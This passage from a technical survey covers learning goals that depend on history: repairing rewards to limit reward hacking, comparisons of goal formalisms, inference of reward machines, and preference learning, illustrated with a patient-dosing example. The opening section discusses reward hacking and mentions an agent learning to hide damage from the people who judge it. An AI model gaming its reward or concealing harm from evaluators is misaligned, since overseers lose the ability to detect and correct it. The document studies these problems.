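People can also watch the agent during training and give new feedback when it goes wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a reward repaired with such feedback and the true reward are unhackable relative to two policies, the reference policy and a new policy that is best under the repaired reward. This means that if the new policy scores higher than the reference policy under the repaired reward, it is at least as good under the true reward. It may still be far from the best policy available.

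Correction within a Markov goal model has the same limit. For the two-dose patient, new feedback can only move the agent from giving both doses to giving none. This prevents the harm, which supports the objection, but leaves the patient untreated. For language models, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

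Correction also depends on people noticing the problem early enough. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In a simulation, people can discard the policy and start again. After deployment, they can do so only if the damage is visible and reversible and the agent hasn't learned to hide it from the people who judge it.

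## Learning richer models of the goal

One bit of memory is enough to represent the two-dose patient's goal, but the learner still has to infer that goal from feedback, and an agent still has to learn to pursue it. Both tasks get harder as the goal model grows.

### Seventeen ways to state a goal

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, or ways of stating a goal. In any given environment, a formalism can produce some policy orderings and not others. Formalism X can express everything that formalism Y can if

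Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every finite environment E,

where Ord_X(E) is the set of policy orderings that X can produce in E. They prove for each of the 289 ordered pairs whether this holds. The result is only a partial order, because in many pairs each formalism can express goals that the other can't.

A complete ranking of policies is the most expressive formalism, since it can express any goal by definition. Ordinary Markov rewards are the least expressive. Two formalisms rank just below the complete ranking, and each can express some goals that the other can't. One assigns an arbitrary number to each policy, and the other ranks occupancy measures without assigning them numbers. Of these two, only the second can express the clinic's lexicographic rule, which puts relief first and uses alertness to break ties. With three drugs, the clinic can reach a continuous range of relief levels, with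 a range of alertness at almost every level. Numbers that represented the rule would have to give each of these levels its own interval, with no overlap between intervals. No such numbers exist, because there are uncountably many levels and only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line.

Five formalisms lower down are closer to practical use. For any two of them, each can express a goal that the other can't.

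| Formalism | Score of a policy | A goal it can express | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised objective | Expected return minus a penalty on the action probabilities in each state | Give each of two drugs to exactly half the patients | Take exactly one dose a day |
| Non-linear function of expected return | f(J), for any function f | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more | The two-dose patient's ordering |
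| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, with a memory of events | The two-dose patient's ordering | Never leave, with all other policies equally bad |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | Never leave, with all other policies equally bad | Rank three certain outcomes as best, middle and worst |
| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step | Never leave, with all other policies equally bad | Prefer one of two routes to the same final state |

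No f(J) can reproduce the two-dose patient's ordering of policies. If p and q are the probabilities of the two doses, any Markov expected return J is constant along parallel straight lines across the square of policies, so f(J) gives all policies on the same line the same score. The true value, p + q − 12pq, changes along every straight line except p = 1/12 and q = 1/12.

Temporal logic and average reward can express the goal "never leave", but reward machines with discounted rewards can't. Suppose an agent starts in state s₀, where one action keeps it there and another takes it to a state from which it can't return. A policy that leaves with probability α at each step is certain to leave eventually, unless α is 0. Under this goal, the policy with α = 0 is therefore best and all others are tied. The table compares this ranking with the one given by a discounted reward of 1 for every step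 in s₀, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| α | Probability of never leaving | Long-run average reward | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 99.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No other reward machine would do better. Discounting makes rewards after some distant step negligible, and before that step a policy with a tiny α almost always behaves like the policy with α = 0. Its expected return therefore approaches that of the policy with α = 0 as α approaches 0. If all policies with a positive α have the same expected return, the policy with α = 0 must have it too. Temporal logic still isn't always the better choice. Discounted return better represents the goal of someone who would rather leave after 10,000 steps than after one.

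### Why the most expressive formalisms are hard to use

Two proofs by Subramani and colleagues suggest why nobody just uses one of the most expressive formalisms. One shows that applying a non-linear function to each trajectory's Markov return and then averaging the results can express as much as averaging any score of whole trajectories. This works by giving each trajectory a different return, which the function maps to that trajectory's value. For the patient, a reward of 1 for a morning dose and 2 for an evening dose gives the four possible days returns of 0 (no dose), 1 (morning only), 2 (evening only) and 3 (both). A function that maps these to 0, 1, 1 and −10 gives their true values.

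The function is effectively a list of values. A month with 60 choices needs 2⁶⁰ different returns, and a standard double-precision number has only 53 significant binary digits. Even with perfect precision, two nearly equal returns could belong to days with completely different values, so a learner could infer nothing about one from experience with the other.

The other proof shows that a function of several expected returns can represent any function of the occupancy measure, provided it has one reward for each possible step. With 100 cells and four actions, this means 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 rewards. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms are tractable in general, but they don't analyse how much computation it takes to optimise them.

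There is also a case for going no further than scoring each trajectory and comparing average scores. If an environment has finitely many trajectories, these averages can express any ranking of probability distributions over trajectories that satisfies continuity and independence. Someone who accepts both axioms therefore has little to gain from a more expressive model, unlike the clinic that prefers a coin toss to either drug.

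The comparison also requires exact orderings, so a formalism fails if it misorders one pair of policies, however little the mistake matters. It covers only finite environments and allows a new reward or formula for each one, so it doesn't test whether one statement of a goal still works after the environment changes. It also considers only stationary policies. Every proof that one formalism can't express another's goals carries over to policies with memory, but some positive results don't. For stationary policies, rankings of occupancy measures can express every goal that reward machines can. This is no longer true when policies have memory, because a reward machine can distinguish the two coin-tossing patients even though their occupancy measures are identical.

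### Inferring a reward machine from behaviour

A demonstrator whose goal depends on history may act differently in the same state after different histories. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use these differences to infer a reward machine without seeing rewards or the machine's internal states. Their learner receives a model of the environment, a label for each state, a maximum size for the machine, and the demonstrator's action probabilities in each state after each sequence of labels. The demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for random choices.

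The method relies on the fact that if the action probabilities in the same environment state differ after two label sequences, those sequences must lead to different machine states. The noisy patient's evening choices depend on whether she took the morning dose, so her machine needs at least two states.

The learner turns each such difference into a condition in a satisfiability problem, where a standard solver can search for true-or-false values of the variables that meet every condition. Each variable represents whether label k takes the machine from state i to state j, so four labels and four machine states give 64 variables. Further conditions require exactly one move for each label in each state. The learner looks for the smallest machine that meets all the conditions.

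Shehab and colleagues prove that a finite depth of history is always enough to recover the machine, up to changes that do not affect the demonstrator's behaviour. Their running example is an agent on a 4-by-4 grid that patrols four rooms in a fixed order.

The guarantee assumes exact action probabilities. Demonstrations can approximate these, but Shehab and colleagues leave open how many the learner would need. Distinguishing a 50% rate from a 55% rate takes about 1,600 observations after each of the two histories, for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the learner tests 1,000 pairs of histories with identical rates, it will find about 50 false differences at that false-alarm rate, and each one forces the machine to separate two histories it should treat the same.

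Someone also has to supply the labels. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) drop this requirement in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. They work out which state trajectories and policy information are sufficient to infer a reward machine without labels. Their learner can also query extensions of particular trajectories, which reduces the data it needs. They demonstrate the method on several grid worlds. As with the grapefruit juice, the relevant event must still affect the recorded states.

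*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) builds reward machines for robots that learn from video. It treats states that experts visit unusually often as subgoals, and builds the machine from the order in which experts visit them. This suits tasks such as stacking blocks, but it suits prohibitions less well, because an expert who follows a rule against taking two doses never visits the state the rule forbids.

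Even a correct reward machine can fail if the agent misreads events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses this problem. Suppose a sensor misses 2% of morning doses, and the agent gives an evening dose whenever it has no record of a morning one. If the patient takes every morning dose, her expected value falls from 1 to 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78. In a task with 100 events and the same error rate, the agent has a 13% chance of recording them all correctly.

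### Preferences generated by an automaton

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, learn a history-dependent reward from comparisons, but the comparisons come from a given automaton and not from people. The automaton encodes a task such as "get the key, open the chest, take the sword, then fight the dragon". A trajectory's score is

w_s × (subgoals completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal),

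with w_s much larger than w_d. The method uses scores only to decide which of two trajectories is better. It then fits a reward r(s, q, a), where q is the automaton's state, by minimising

Σ max(0, m − [R(preferred) − R(other)]).

R is the discounted sum of rewards, and the loss is zero once every preferred trajectory has an R at least m higher than that of the trajectory it was compared with. A standard algorithm trains the agent on the learned reward, with q added to the state. The "static" version does this once, while the "dynamic" version repeats it, using the agent's new trajectories for new comparisons and improving the reward and policy in turn.

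According to their theorem, the resulting policy is nearly optimal under the true goal, with high probability. This result relies heavily on the assumption that the learned return is close to the true return on most trajectories, which correct comparisons don't guarantee. Suppose an automaton ranks one dose above none and none above two. Learned returns of 2, 1 and 0 satisfy every comparison with a margin of 1, although the true values are 1, 0 and −10. Now suppose a faulty dispenser gives one dose on 80% of days and two on the rest. Its average learned return is 1.6, above the 1 for no medicine, but its true average is −1.2. The theorem also puts any error on unusual trajectories into a separate term without limiting its size, and the policy may favour those trajectories.

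Alinejad and colleagues test the two versions on four grid worlds, a hill-climbing task with limited energy and a simulated warehouse robot with a 12-dimensional state. The baselines are a hand-written reward, a simpler automaton-based reward, a reward machine and a temporal-logic method. The main metric is reward per cumulative step, which measures how efficiently an agent learns. The dynamic version did best in two grid worlds, and both versions were competitive in the other two. In the hill-climbing and warehouse tasks, both beat all the baselines.

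A variant of the scoring gives each automaton transition a value learned in a simpler environment. This helped agents learn the same tasks on larger grids, up to 20 by 20. Alinejad and colleagues checked the scores on 200 trajectories from the dragon task and found a correlation of 0.87 with total reward and a rank correlation of 0.92 with subgoals completed. The rank correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the combined score used for this check counts completed subgoals. In a more informative test, they restarted the agent where 200 partial trajectories ended. It completed the task 94% of the time after high-scoring trajectories and 73% after low-scoring ones.

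These results show that a learned reward can turn a known automaton into a useful training signal. But the automaton already contains the goal, so the results don't show that anyone can recover an unknown goal from human judgments. Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge that building an automaton for a large environment is difficult.

### Networks that learn what to remember

A neural network can learn its own memory, so nobody has to list events or draw an automaton. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), Early and colleagues borrow a method for data with labels on groups but not on their members. Each trajectory is a group with a known total, and each step is a member with an unknown reward. A recurrent network passes a memory h from step to step, and training adjusts it until the rewards add up to the label:

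hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ), and G = Σₜ r(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The learned rewards were accurate enough to train successful agents on several simulated tasks. But the labels were numerical returns from simulated judges, which contain far more information than a person's choice between two clips.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim and colleagues, 2023) learns from real human comparisons of clips. It gives each step a reward that depends on earlier steps and a weight that depends on the whole clip, then puts the weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula. The agents learned control tasks on which earlier methods failed. But the method differs from those methods in both its memory and its weights, so the result doesn't show which change helped. It also doesn't show that the judges' goal depended on history.

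Judges could also give reasons for their preferences. Hwang and colleagues collect a reason with each preference, but use it to learn a reward without memory. Reasons could be especially useful to a learner with memory, because a reason like "This day is worse because she had already taken a dose" identifies the relevant event, which the learner would otherwise have to infer from choices alone.

### What a judge would have to compare

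Giving the reward model memory is enough to learn a goal that scores whole trajectories. Learning goals about risk, several objectives or what remains possible requires changing the kind of comparisons the model is trained on.

Comparisons between guaranteed returns don't reveal a judge's attitude to risk. She will prefer a return of 11 to 5 and 5 to 0 whether she values returns directly or by their square roots. To learn her attitude to risk, one can ask which guaranteed return is as good as an even chance of 11 or 0. She should answer 5.5 if she is neutral to risk and 2.75 if she values returns by their square roots.

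The clinic's judge similarly needs to compare policies rather than individual patients. If she prefers a policy that averages 2 for relief and 2 for alertness to one that averages 4 and 0 and to one that averages 0 and 4, no weighted sum fits her answers. If average relief must instead reach a threshold between 0 and 4, six error-free answers can locate the threshold to within 0.1 when each question halves the remaining range.

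Behaviour can reveal a constraint, but often not how strict it is. Suppose a model of a worker's goal predicts that she will take a shortcut through a door on half of her trips, but she takes a longer route ten times in a row. Under the model, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, so something about the door probably matters. Either she must never use it, or using it carries a moderate penalty. These explanations make different predictions only when the longer route becomes much worse for her, for instance during a fire.

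In the example of the robot and the locking door, the judge has to see the same route in two buildings and know which door locks, because videos of the route alone would be identical.

### More data, more ambiguity and new errors

A larger goal model can represent the right reward, but the data may not be enough to identify it. If the data contain no days with two doses, a model with memory can fit every comparison whatever reward it assigns to an evening dose that follows a morning one. Most training methods favour simple or small rewards, so the learner might still add the rewards for the two doses and score the day at 2.

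The number of unknowns also grows quickly. A reward that depends on thirty yes-or-no events needs 30 numbers if their effects add up, 465 if pairs can interact, and more than a billion if every combination can have its own value. A learner that tests all 435 pairs at a 5% false-alarm rate will find about 22 interactions even if none exist. Optimising the learned reward can then favour combinations that it overrates by chance. A Markov reward can't overrate combinations in this way, so the richer model can do worse when the goal really is Markov.

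A model with memory can also learn a judge's errors as part of the goal. It would perfectly fit both answers from the suspicious judge in the pillbox example. A Markov learner could not fit both, and that failure would at least reveal a problem.

If the agent has to infer past events, its model of the environment becomes another source of error. Zolnouri and Cayci calculate the reward of an action as an average over the possible hidden states:

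r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a),

where b(s) is the probability that the agent assigns to state s. Suppose the patient has taken a morning dose on 10% of evenings, but the learner's model says 5%. An evening dose is really worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.2 on average. If the learner knows this average and the value of a single dose, it will infer a reward of −23 for the second dose, because 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 23 = −0.2. Its reward reproduces the average exactly but exaggerates the harm by a factor of two.

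Finally, the policy needs the same memory as the reward. Without it, the policy can't act on the goal even if the learned reward is perfect, as in the example of the dispenser that couldn't observe the morning dose. A reward machine adds a small, known set of states to the environment. A recurrent network may add dozens of continuous values, and the agent may rarely see the same combination twice.

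### Staying uncertain about the goal model

A learner can assign probabilities to several goal models and update them as feedback arrives, rather than choosing one model in advance. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to "each dose is worth 1" and a 10% chance to the patient's true goal. Both models fit comparisons between no dose and one dose equally well, so those comparisons leave the probabilities unchanged. The expected value of two doses is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, which is below the certain 1 from a single dose. The learner therefore gives one dose, and would do so whenever the probability of the harmful interaction exceeded one twelfth.

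The learner can also use its uncertainty to choose what to ask. If a judge says that one dose is better than two, the probability of the interaction rises from 10% to 29%, and after three such answers it reaches 85%. If she prefers two doses, the probability falls almost to zero.

Inferring a goal from feedback works only if the possibilities considered include the right kind of goal. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a probability distribution over rewards from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. It uses a separate formula for how the reward produces each kind of feedback, so nobody has to choose weights for combining them. A neural network predicts a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action. With simulated feedback, learning from several kinds gave better results than learning from one, and the resulting policies were more robust to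 changes in the environment.

Every candidate reward in MAVRL is still a function of one state and action. If the data contain each dose many times but never both on the same day, the variance for each step can become small, so it does not indicate that the combination is new.

The formula for emergency stops could even hide the problem. It makes a stop more likely as past mistakes accumulate:

P(stop at time τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ),

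where Δₜ is how much worse the action at time t was than the best one, λ sets how strict the supervisor is, and ρ sets how quickly old mistakes fade. With λ and ρ both 1 and a Δ of 0.7 per dose, the chance of a stop is 50% after one dose and 75% after two. A nurse who objects only to the second dose may therefore look like one who finds every dose slightly harmful.

Wider uncertainty creates a new problem because the learner needs a common scale to average different goal models. Both models of the patient assign one dose a value of 1, which fixes the scale. But a temporal formula scores a policy between 0 and 1, while a discounted reward may reach 100. An agent that averages the two without adjustment will almost ignore the formula, even if it gives both models equal probability. Comparisons within each model don't determine how to convert one scale into the other.

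### Training on preferences without a reward

Another response is to skip the reward model, as direct preference optimisation does for language models, but the policy can reintroduce the Markov assumption.

The method scores a trajectory by adding up the rewards that the policy implies for its steps. If the policy's only input is the current state, each reward depends only on the current step. Suppose the reference policy gives each dose half the time, the penalty strength β is 1, and judges compare all six pairs of the patient's days equally often. The best fit is then the same as for a Markov reward, with a score of −0.88 per dose. The resulting policy gives each dose independently 29% of the time, and its true value is about −0.44.

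A policy that remembers the morning dose can fit the judges' answers exactly. It gives a morning dose alone on 42% of days, an evening dose alone on another 42%, and two doses almost never. Its true value is about 0.84, and a smaller β would bring it close to 1. The improvement comes from memory, and a history-based reward followed by ordinary training with the same penalty would lead to the same policy.

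Missing data cause the same problem as before. If judges only compare no dose with one dose, a policy with memory can fit their answers perfectly whatever its probability of giving a second dose. If that probability stays at one half, the policy gives two doses on 30% of all days, and its true value is about −2.4.

Such a policy is also hard to reuse when the environment changes. Like a learned advantage, its action probabilities depend on both what people want and how the old environment worked, so the agent may ignore a new shortcut.
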